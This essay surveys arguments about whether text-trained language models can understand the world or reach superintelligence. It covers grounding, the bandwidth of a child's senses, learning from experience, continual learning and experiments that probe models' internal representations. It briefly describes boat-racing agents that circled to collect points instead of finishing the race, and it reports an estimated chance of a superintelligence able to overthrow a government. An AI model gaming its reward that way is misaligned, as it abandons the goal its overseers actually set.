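Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought AI researchers should have started with perception and action rather than reasoning. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots with no central reasoning unit. Many simple processes ran in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action, and the robots found their way around ordinary offices without supervision.

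Brooks's case for this approach, which he developed further in *Intelligence without reason* (1991), begins with evolution. Human intelligence grew out of abilities that other animals share. Evolution took billions of years to produce creatures that perceive and move well, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that perceiving and acting are the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. He therefore argued that researchers should start with robots and build AI up from there.

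In *Intelligence without Robots*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents. An operating system or a database is also a real environment where an agent can observe, act and face consequences, and experiments there are much cheaper. Today's coding agents work in such environments.

Hans Moravec, another roboticist, had described the same pattern in 1988. Computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but could not perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. The pattern became known as Moravec's paradox. Yann LeCun relied on it in Seoul in October 2026. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he said that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can, and that understanding language "turns out to be easy" while understanding the real world does not.

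Moravec's paradox counts against superintelligence only if machines can't be built to reason without first being built to perceive and act. Evolution followed that order because it could only modify animals that already had to find food. LLM developers start from text written by people, who could already perceive and act. Without the extra premise, the paradox implies almost the opposite of what the critics conclude. If reasoning is easier for machines than clearing a table, they should overtake people at cognitive work before they do at housework.

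### The octopus

Two computational linguists produced the most influential version for language models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a set of pairs:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use those expressions to get across. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. The argument then has three steps:

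1. Intents concern something outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text receives the expressions and never the intents.
3. Nobody can learn how two things are related from examples of only one of them.

It follows that such a system cannot learn meaning, whatever its size.

They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who chat through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict one islander's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked, the octopus can offer only vague praise because it doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks,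 the octopus can't help.

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. One of its answers was to punch the bear and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They argued that this sum was beyond any pure language model. In the same year as their paper, OpenAI reported results for GPT-3, which had also learned only by predicting text. After seeing worked examples, GPT-3 got two-digit additions right practically every time and three-digit ones about 80 percent of the time. Fewer than 1 percent of the three-digit problems appeared in its training data, so it had not simply memorised them.

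That result undermines the third step. A relation between two things can leave traces in one of them, and people write about coconuts, ropes and catapults in ways that reflect how those objects behave. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text is irrelevant because people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system that generalises doesn't need to memorise them.

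Bender and Koller also make two concessions that matter more now than in 2020. They accept that language can be about abstract worlds such as bank accounts and file systems, and that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of the programming language Java from unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input, if its developers equip it to interpret them. Developers now train models by rewarding them for writing code that passes tests. On Bender and Koller's own terms, this gives models partial grounding in programming, which makes up most of the work of AI research.

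### Whether thought needs senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers reduces these arguments to two premises: language models lack senses, and genuine thought requires them. He focuses mostly on the second, asking whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything. The medieval philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a floating man whom God creates in mid-air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and who would still know that he existed.

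According to Chalmers, a being without senses could apparently judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. It could also think about itself, about logic and causes, and even about a physical theory in which certain quantities are related by certain laws. He then considers objections, such as the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience, or that all thinking involves the body. He finds each claim plausible for some thoughts but implausible as a claim about all thought. For example, the concept of red probably depends on seeing red, but the concept of two does not seem to depend on seeing anything.

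Language makes up for much of what a thinker without senses would lack. Someone who has only read about Barack Obama can still think about him, because Obama helped cause the sentences they read. But a being whose only input was text would have an incomplete grasp of colours, pain and dancing, and arguably of space.

A critic can reject Chalmers's step from "conceivable" to "possible". Chalmers admits that his arguments are far from conclusive, and he does not conclude that LLMs think. But his examples put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that mathematics or programming requires sight. He adds that versions of GPT-4 with and without image input scored about equally on standard exams. Such exams are mostly text, so this is weaker evidence than it may appear.

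### LeCun and the four-year-old

LeCun makes the most specific case against LLMs. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote, in a passage Chalmers quotes, that the knowledge of LLMs "begins and ends with more words". In May 2024 he told reporters that LLMs had a very limited understanding of logic, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Meta AI Chief*. By October 2025 he was predicting that they would be obsolete within five years, The Financial News (2025) reported. In April 2026 he called them "completely helpless" in the physical world, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown* (2026).

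LeCun's conclusion has stayed the same, but his account of what LLMs can do has changed. In Seoul in October 2026, he said LLMs excel at coding and mathematics. He told journalists there that outside those fields, current AI replays knowledge people have accumulated, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

His best-known argument compares a model's training text with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumes that the two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, each carrying a byte per second, which makes two megabytes a second:

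$$16{,}000 \text{ h} \times 3{,}600 \text{ s/h} \times 2 \times 10^6 \text{ bytes/s} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

A large model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes at three bytes per token, which would take a person over 400,000 years to read. A small child has taken in as much data as the largest models, nearly all of it visual, and has learned how objects fall, roll and block one another from view. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

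Published versions of LeCun's comparison between a child's visual data and a language model's training text use different figures. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the child receives 10¹⁴ bytes, but the optic nerve rate it gives, 20 megabytes a second, would produce 10¹⁵. That rate comes from an older version, reproduced in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025). The older version assumed that each optic nerve fibre carried ten bytes a second and that the text came to only about 10¹³ bytes, so the child had received about 50 times as much data. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, an account of a talk LeCun gave in Paris, the two amounts are about equal. LeCun's conclusion hasn't changed even though the child's lead has disappeared, so the ratio can't be what supports it.

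Raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, partly because consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical. By some estimates, the optic nerve carries only 1 to 10 megabits of useful information a second, or roughly 0.07 to 0.7 × 10¹⁴ bytes over 16,000 hours. Text would also shrink under compression, though by less. LeCun answers that a system that learns by prediction needs redundancy, and he is right that pure noise, which can't be compressed, would teach it nothing. But if redundancy is an advantage, counting bytes can't settle how much there is to learn.

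Text also has the advantage, not counted in the sum, that people have already selected what goes into it. Astronomers spent centuries observing Mars and then wrote down its orbit, which nobody could work out from a toddler's view of a kitchen. Written language records much of what people have sensed and what they inferred from it. It contains much less about things people rarely bother to write down, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

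People who are blind from birth are a more direct test, since they receive no visual data and still reason normally. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any comparison of models with children should include blind and deafblind people. Blind people show that intelligence does not depend on visual data, but they do not show that a mind can do without any senses, because they still hear, touch things and move around. Chalmers points out that even Helen Keller had touch, taste and smell, and was born able to see and hear.

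Frank (2023) estimates that a child has heard at most 60 million words by age five, about 500,000 times fewer than the number of tokens in LeCun's example. Sensory data may make up the difference, or children may have a better way of learning, but these figures don't show which.

### Noise and accumulating errors

Developers could answer the bandwidth argument by training on video, but LeCun thinks this will fail if they use the same method they now use for text. He explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that a language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions.

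The number alone is not a serious obstacle, because a thousand-token passage also has an astronomical number of versions, and language models handle that by predicting one token at a time. LeCun's deeper point is about detail that no one could predict. If a ball is equally likely to bounce left or right, a network trained to minimise its average error on each pixel will draw a faint ball on both sides, which never happens. His proposed systems avoid this by predicting only an abstract representation of the outcome, not each pixel.

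Developers can also get around unpredictable detail in video by training a model to produce one plausible future at a time. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in small steps, do this and can make sharp video. Whether they learn physics in the process has to be tested by experiment. LeCun also objects that converting images into tokens and mixing them with text misses most of what makes the physical world work. But he concedes that unpredictable detail is "not too much of a problem" in language, so this argument applies to what models can learn from video and doesn't limit what they can do with text.

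Another of his arguments applies to text directly. In a 2023 lecture at New York University, LeCun supposed that every token a model writes has some chance e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is right 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is right less than once in 20,000 attempts. He concluded that long outputs were bound to go wrong and that no amount of training would fix this without a redesign.

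The mathematics is correct, but it wrongly assumes that a model cannot recover from mistakes. A reasoning model can notice that a line of thought has failed and try another, and a coding agent can run its program and read the error message. If a model finds and repairs 99 of every 100 mistakes, the effective error rate falls to one in 100,000, and the 10,000-token answer is right about 90 percent of the time. The mathematical results of 2026 would be close to impossible if errors accumulated as the formula assumes. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun himself says that a system can run programs and check proofs. His argument still has some force where no such check exists, as in choosing which research question to pursue.

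LeCun adds that a pure LLM does no searching and just produces one token after another, whereas a good planner would compare possible actions by predicting their results. He calls generating many answers and picking the best a very primitive form of search. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM* illustrates the complaint with a question that many models got wrong, whether someone should walk to a car wash 100 metres away. The models recommended walking because it was so close, an answer that overlooks the need to get the car there too. This is a failure to think through an action, though everything needed to answer correctly is available in text. LeCun predicted in the same interview that the need for a new paradigm would be obvious to everyone by early 2027. In December 2026 it was still disputed.

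### LeCun against Brown

LeCun defended these views in a public debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, at *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*, an event hosted by the Brooklyn arts centre Pioneer Works. According to The Decoder, Brown compared next-token prediction to natural selection. He argued that evolution selects for little more than leaving offspring but has, over enough time, produced eyes and brains, so a simple training goal need not produce a simple result. He cited models that solved Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data, and studies that found models had developed internal pathways for mathematics that nobody had programmed. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off. LeCun replied that there was still no robot that could clear the dinner table or fill a dishwasher.

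Brown and LeCun were both right about the facts they chose, but they disagree about what success in mathematics indicates. Brown sees it as an early case of a general ability that will keep spreading, while LeCun sees it as a special case because mathematics uses discrete symbols and proofs can be checked. The acceleration in pretraining during 2026 supports Brown's view that progress had not levelled off, but it does not address LeCun's point about the dishwasher.

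### From physical skill to superintelligence

If all these arguments were sound, Bender and Koller, like Harnad, would have shown that a text-trained system doesn't understand what it writes. That would matter a great deal to philosophy, but it need not change when superintelligence arrives. Bender and Koller recognise this in the case of translation. If a system trained only on separate texts in two languages translated as well as one trained on matched sentence pairs, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The same reasoning applies to any other cognitive task, so a system could be superintelligent, as forecasters define the word, without understanding anything in Bender and Koller's sense.

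Brooks, Moravec and, in much of his evidence, LeCun point to AI's lack of physical skill. That would delay high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which includes physical work, but not necessarily superintelligence, because a system that can't do physical work might still surpass every mathematician, programmer and lawyer.

A critic who argues that a model without physical skill cannot be superintelligent has to show that some cognitive work depends on the knowledge behind that skill. LeCun comes close in *Learning Abstractions* when he says, "if we can do video, we can do everything," but this claims only that video is sufficient for intelligence, while his case against LLMs depends on its being necessary. More promising examples are jobs like designing a robot's gripper or judging whether a new surgical technique will work, where people reason at a desk about how matter behaves. A model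 with large, lasting gaps in this kind of work would not be superintelligent, even if it were excellent at mathematics.

Even then, scaled LLMs might reach superintelligence indirectly, by inventing a system that learns from video. AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, the two fields that LeCun now treats as exceptions. He still doubts that models will invent such a system, because he believes a few conceptual breakthroughs are missing and expects AI to work for a long time as research assistants under human direction. His doubt is about whether LLMs can have new ideas, and the arguments about grounding, bandwidth and robots don't show that they can't.

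## Arguments that models must learn from their own experience

Some critics of LLMs object that a model learns from records of what other people did and then stops learning after its release. They don't object to a mind without a body. The missing experience could be entirely digital, made up of games, software or a company's email, so the replies to Harnad and LeCun don't answer this complaint. It also bears more directly on when superintelligence might arrive, because people get better at AI research by doing it.

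### The limits of imitation

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Rich Sutton, gives two reasons why human data will limit what a model can do. Developers are running out of good text, and the most valuable discoveries in mathematics and science have not been written down yet. A model can learn to match people by imitating them, but to surpass them it needs another source of information. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, used a proof checker. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and produced about 100 million more by trial and error. Silver has since founded a company to pursue learning from experience.

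An assistant today usually handles one conversation and then starts over. Silver and Sutton want its experience to be a single stream lasting months or years, so that it can accept a worse result now for a better one later. For example, a health assistant connected to a watch could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice based on what happened.

They also want models to learn from "grounded rewards", which are based on the consequences of a model's actions. When developers train a model on human preferences, a rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the model can't learn that an idea the rater disliked would have worked. A grounded reward might be a resting heart rate or an exam result. The user would choose the goal, and a second network would combine the relevant measurements into a reward and adjust the combination if the user was unhappy.

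Such rewards can encourage the wrong behavior. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. User feedback would catch a mistake like that, but only if the user noticed it.

The last part of the proposal is planning. Models learn much of their reasoning from human writing and may inherit its errors. Silver and Sutton note that a model trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in theological terms, and that people got past such ideas by testing them against the world. They want agents to predict what their actions will do, compare the prediction with the result, and reason in whatever form works best, even if it isn't a human language.

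In 2026, LLMs solved mathematical problems that had defeated everyone who tried them, which counts against the idea that LLMs can't get beyond their human data. But the models had also practised on problems that a program could mark, which is close to what Silver and Sutton recommended. The results therefore also support the idea that imitation alone would not have been enough.

### Whether a language model has a goal

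Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and said that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. A rain forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, but a text prediction can be checked only against what somebody wrote next. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was itself a goal, Sutton replied that it wasn't, because it changes nothing in the world. He argued that without a goal, no action is better than another, so what happens in the world can't be used to correct the model. He therefore doubted that developers could start with an LLM and add experience later.

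The obvious reply is RL on checkable tasks, since a model that has to make a program pass its tests has a goal, and the tests show whether it succeeded. When Patel brought up mathematics problems, Sutton answered that working out the consequences of assumptions is very different from learning how the world behaves. The distinction is fair, but it is less clear for coding agents, because an agent that runs unfamiliar software, sees it crash and tries something else is learning how a small piece of the world behaves.

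In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued more narrowly that for RL to work well, a task has to be repeatable as well as checkable. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a coding task and see which approaches succeed, but can't send them all through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon will detect and block them. Patel thinks this is one reason why models have learned to use computers more slowly than they have learned to program. Developers can build copies of popular websites, but nobody can copy an election, a court case or a new company, and the results of those may take years to arrive. AI companies are betting that skills from repeatable tasks will carry over to tasks that can't be repeated.

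### The employee who improves

Even if RL supplies a goal during training, an ordinary model's weights don't change when it makes a mistake after deployment. In a June 2025 essay, Patel gave this as his main reason for expecting slow progress (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent over 100 hours trying to get LLMs to clean up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. A model would often write four bad paragraphs and then make good suggestions after seeing his corrections, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things over months.

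In an invented example, a new video editor's first cut needs 40 corrections, and each week the editor permanently stops making a tenth of the remaining mistakes. A model's first cut needs only 25, but its weights are fixed. The model in the last row keeps notes, which can prevent half of its mistakes.

| Editor | Corrections in the first week | Corrections after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 3 |
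| Model that starts afresh | 25 | 25 |
| Model with a file of notes | 25 | 13 |

The person overtakes the first model in the sixth week. The second model's performance depends on how much of the job people can put into words, which Patel thinks is often very little. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and gives the next one written instructions. No set of instructions, however long, would let a beginner play well on the first attempt.

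In a reply to the essay, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research called the difference one of degree. People learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what RL does. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but they are improving on both counts. He also thought Patel had chosen atypical tasks. When models failed at a few hours of software engineering, he said, it was usually because they got confused, which six months on the job would not have fixed.

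Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noted that AI companies were paying experts to create practice tasks for web browsers and Excel. He argued that this was a waste of money if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't. This oversimplifies, because a company may reasonably teach a common skill once and share it with every copy of a model, as Patel partly conceded. His better example came from a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job contains hundreds of such small tasks, so building a training programme for each wouldn't be worth the money.

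### Remedies that leave the weights alone

The simplest remedy is to lengthen the context, which is the text and images that a model can take into account at once. Models can learn a lot this way. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

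Six months of work would be a very long context. In Llama 3 70B, an open model that Patel uses as a reference, each token takes 320 kilobytes of memory. At 2,000 words an hour, 1,000 hours of reading and conversation would need a little under a terabyte. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so 1,000 hours would need 320 terabytes. Newer designs use less memory. Models also tend to get worse as the context fills up. Dario Amodei told Patel that this can happen when a company trains a model on shorter contexts than its customers use.

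Written notes are much cheaper. A coding agent can summarise a long session, clear its context and continue from the summary. Patel found that Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had made together because the summary omitted the reason for it. He still argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) that notes would not be enough for whole jobs.

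ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, gives a direct comparison between notes and a fuller memory. It has 135 simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then win in as few actions as possible. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tested the games on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Together they solved every game, and each person got through about nine in a 90-minute session. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

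Models did terribly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had almost perfect scores, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize tested it in two ways. In one, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, the software kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed the older parts when the record grew too long.

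| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

With preserved reasoning and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was at first the second-best player's performance and later moved closer to typical play, so the spring and September scores are not strictly comparable. But a more lenient baseline would account for only a small part of such a large rise.

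The notes-only scores support Patel's view that a model loses a great deal when it has to write its experience down. But in the other column, a model with fixed weights learned unfamiliar rules in fewer actions than people needed, which is evidence against the claim that such models can't learn from experience at all. The main limitation is duration. People spent about ten minutes on each game, with fixed rules and clear goals, while a job can keep changing for years.

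### Remedies that change the weights

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. The direct fix is to update a model's weights with what it learns on the job.

Companies can already train models on experience from real use when millions of users teach the same lesson. The coding tool Cursor handles over 400 million autocomplete requests a day and retrains its model on which suggestions programmers accept. In September 2025, Cursor reported that the retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. But a video editor learns from one employer and a few dozen videos, which is far too little data for this method.

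Changing the weights for one new task can also damage what the model already knew. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* discusses this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, and Zweiger, Pari and colleagues observed it in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). They had a small model write study notes about a passage, trained the weights on those notes, and then asked questions without showing the passage. The model answered 33.5 percent of the questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47 percent after training on notes it had learned to write through RL. But as the model was trained on more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones.

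Patel has more hope for on-policy self-distillation, which uses two copies of one model. The teacher has the whole record of a work session in its context, and the student does not. The student attempts a task, and the training algorithm compares the two copies' predictions at every token of the attempt:

$$\text{Loss} = \sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

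Here x is the task, $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far, c is the record of the session, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Training reduces this difference, so the student begins to act as if it remembered the session. Ordinary RL gives one reward for a whole attempt, but this method gives a signal at every token and doesn't need a program to mark the answer. The student can learn only what the teacher learned within its context, so the method depends on the remedies above.

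A more speculative idea, which Patel calls dreaming, is for a model to build a simulation of its workplace and practise there. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, did something similar with Atari games, which are much easier to simulate than an office. Patel thinks EfficientZero would probably beat a novice after both had played a new game for two hours, because it played dozens of imagined games for each step it took in the real one.

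### How much practice people need

All these methods would work better if models needed fewer examples. Learning to drive is the usual comparison between people and models. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, and Transformer's writer had 50 hours. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles on real roads, which at 25 miles an hour is 8 million hours, or 160,000 times as much practice as the writer had.

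A fairer comparison would include the teenager's childhood. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours of watching things move, which cuts the ratio to about 86. Patel puts the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 even with childhood included, which is right only if Waymo's billions of simulated miles also count. The two drivers are also not equally good. New teenage drivers crash often, and Waymo needs much of its mileage to deal with rare events and to show that its cars are safe. People clearly learn to drive with less data, but the size of their advantage depends heavily on which data is counted.

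Evolution's contribution to human learning is harder to count. Amodei thinks models start out much blanker than people do, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Pretraining would then be partly a substitute for evolution, and learning within the context would fall somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Its roughly three billion letters, at two bits each, come to 0.75 gigabytes, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. He thinks evolution used that space to store a very good learning method, including the goals that a child's brain trains itself on. This does little to settle the disagreement, since critics say LLMs lack a learning method that good. Patel's stronger point is that evolution doesn't explain why a model that has finished pretraining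 still needs so many examples of each new skill.

Bigger networks need less data to reach a given loss, so perhaps size will close the gap. The scaling formula from Hoffmann and colleagues suggests otherwise. If a developer has split its computation in the best way, the size penalty is b/a times the data penalty. An infinitely large network would have no size penalty, so the data penalty could grow to fill the space, and the developer could reduce the data by a factor of:

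$$\left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

This is 8.5 with the original constants, close to Patel's figure of about ten, and 7 with Epoch AI's corrected constants. Patel estimates that people hear and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, at least 50,000 times fewer than a leading model is trained on. A larger network of the same kind can't make up that difference, although a better design or better data might.

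Companies may not need to close the gap in learning efficiency. Training is a one-time cost that a company can spread over billions of sessions, so even very inefficient training can pay for itself. In a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that existing methods will transform a great deal without solving learning efficiency. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people. He estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations, so a training run of 10²⁷ operations would equal more than 3,000 lifetimes. If a machine learned as efficiently as a person, with the same amount of computation, it could become vastly superhuman almost at once.

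### Patel's change of mind

In a June 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a person does. In a comment on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expected automated researchers to find a way to build such AI sooner. Patel rejected that argument in December because he found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build one that had it.

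Eleven months later, Patel accepted it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027, though earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. He was influenced by evidence from inside AI companies and by developments in mathematics. Models had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions, but showed little sign of being able to ask deep questions of their own. Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value a new theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want to make the next model better, which they can measure by its loss on unseen text or by how quickly it masters a new video game.

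His view of the models themselves has not changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says GPT-6 still "can't be my video editor". But he no longer assumes that a researcher must already have an ability in order to invent it. That assumption was always doubtful, since engineers can build aeroplanes without being able to fly themselves.

Critics asked where the training data would come from if AI companies still need experts to supply it. Patel cites a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better network designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and from synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without other experts. But the study covers only pretraining, and in June Patel had described hundreds of experts writing examples for each new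 skill at a later stage of training. The study doesn't show that automated researchers could replace those experts.

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, doesn't expect faster AI progress to lead to general superintelligence. He expects models to become superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years, which will make experiments much easier to run, but he doesn't expect this to make models dramatically different in nature. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, interviewed by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could outcompete people.

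Continual learning may be one of the harder problems for automated researchers, because it takes a long time to measure well. They could try a new learning method on hundreds of unfamiliar games in a day, but finding out whether it produces a good video editor after six months could take six months, unless the short tests predict the result of the long one.

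## Experiments on what language models know about the world

If text contains no information about the world, a model trained only on text should learn patterns in the text and nothing about what produced them. Researchers have tested this mostly with small networks trained from scratch on artificial data, because then they know exactly what there is to learn and can check whether the network has learned it.

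### A board recovered from a list of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them, so one move can change many squares. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network only to predict the next move, using move lists from 20 million random legal games. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as E6. The network received no rules, no picture of the board, and no information about which squares are next to each other, such as E6 and E7.

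After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li's team removed every game with one particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained the network again. It still predicted an illegal move 0.02 percent of the time on games it had not been trained on.

To find out how the network managed this, the team used *probes*. A probe is a simple program that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. At any layer, that activity is a list of numbers x (512 of them in this network). The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the list by a grid of learned weights W:

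$$\hat{y} = Wx$$

Here ŷ is three scores for one square of the board, one each for empty, black and white, and the highest score is the probe's prediction. A slightly more complex probe has two layers. The researchers trained both kinds on 80 percent of their examples and tested them on the rest. The table gives the share of squares that the probes got wrong, at the model's best layer in each case.

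| What the network had learned from | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Human tournament games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| 20 million random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The first row is a control. Even an untrained network passes on some information about its input, so a probe can do fairly well without the network having learned anything. The large drop in the last column shows that training had put the state of the board into the network's activity, apparently in a form that a linear probe could not read. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then showed that linear probes did work on the same network when they classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A probe can therefore fail even when the network contains the information,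 because researchers have looked for it in the wrong form.

A probe can also succeed when the network doesn't use the information, because the probe is itself trained and may work out an answer that the network never does. Li's team therefore changed the network's activity partway through a calculation, until the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour, and checked whether the predicted moves fitted the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 if the edit had done nothing. The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was evidently using its internal board to choose moves.

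This is a clear counterexample to Bender and Koller's octopus argument that nobody can learn how symbols relate to something else by studying the symbols alone. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a list of moves completely determines the board, and no description of a kitchen is that complete. The network also needed a great deal of data, while a person can learn the rules in a few minutes. When it was trained on about 112,000 human tournament games, 5 percent of its top predictions were illegal moves.

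### Maps inside a full-size model

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of almost 40,000 places through each of the Llama 2 models, LLMs that Meta trained on ordinary text. They recorded each model's internal activity at the end of each name and trained linear probes to predict the place's latitude and longitude from that activity. They did the same with dates, such as the years in which historical figures died.

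They scored the probes with R², the share of the variation in the true answers that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death. It was only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of them obscure schools and churches. Larger models did better on all of these, and more complex probes scored only slightly higher.

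Gurnee and Tegmark point out that their probe could produce a reasonable world map even if the model recorded only which country each city is in. The probe could learn each country's average latitude and longitude during its training and put every city at the centre of its country, so the coordinates would come from the probe rather than the model. To test for this, they trained the probe with one whole country left out at a time. Errors roughly doubled but stayed far below those of random guessing. Places in the missing country tended to appear in the right direction but at the wrong distance, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the model has a map of its own. They also found individual neurons that track location or date, and simple interventions on those neurons suggested that the model uses them.

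It isn't surprising that a model can learn geography from text, since people often write about which towns are near each other and which places lie north of others. The result is still evidence against the view that a text-trained model knows only which words go together. It bears less on LeCun's complaint, because a map doesn't change, and Gurnee and Tegmark say explicitly that what they found is not a model of causes and effects.

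### The taxi model that gets lost

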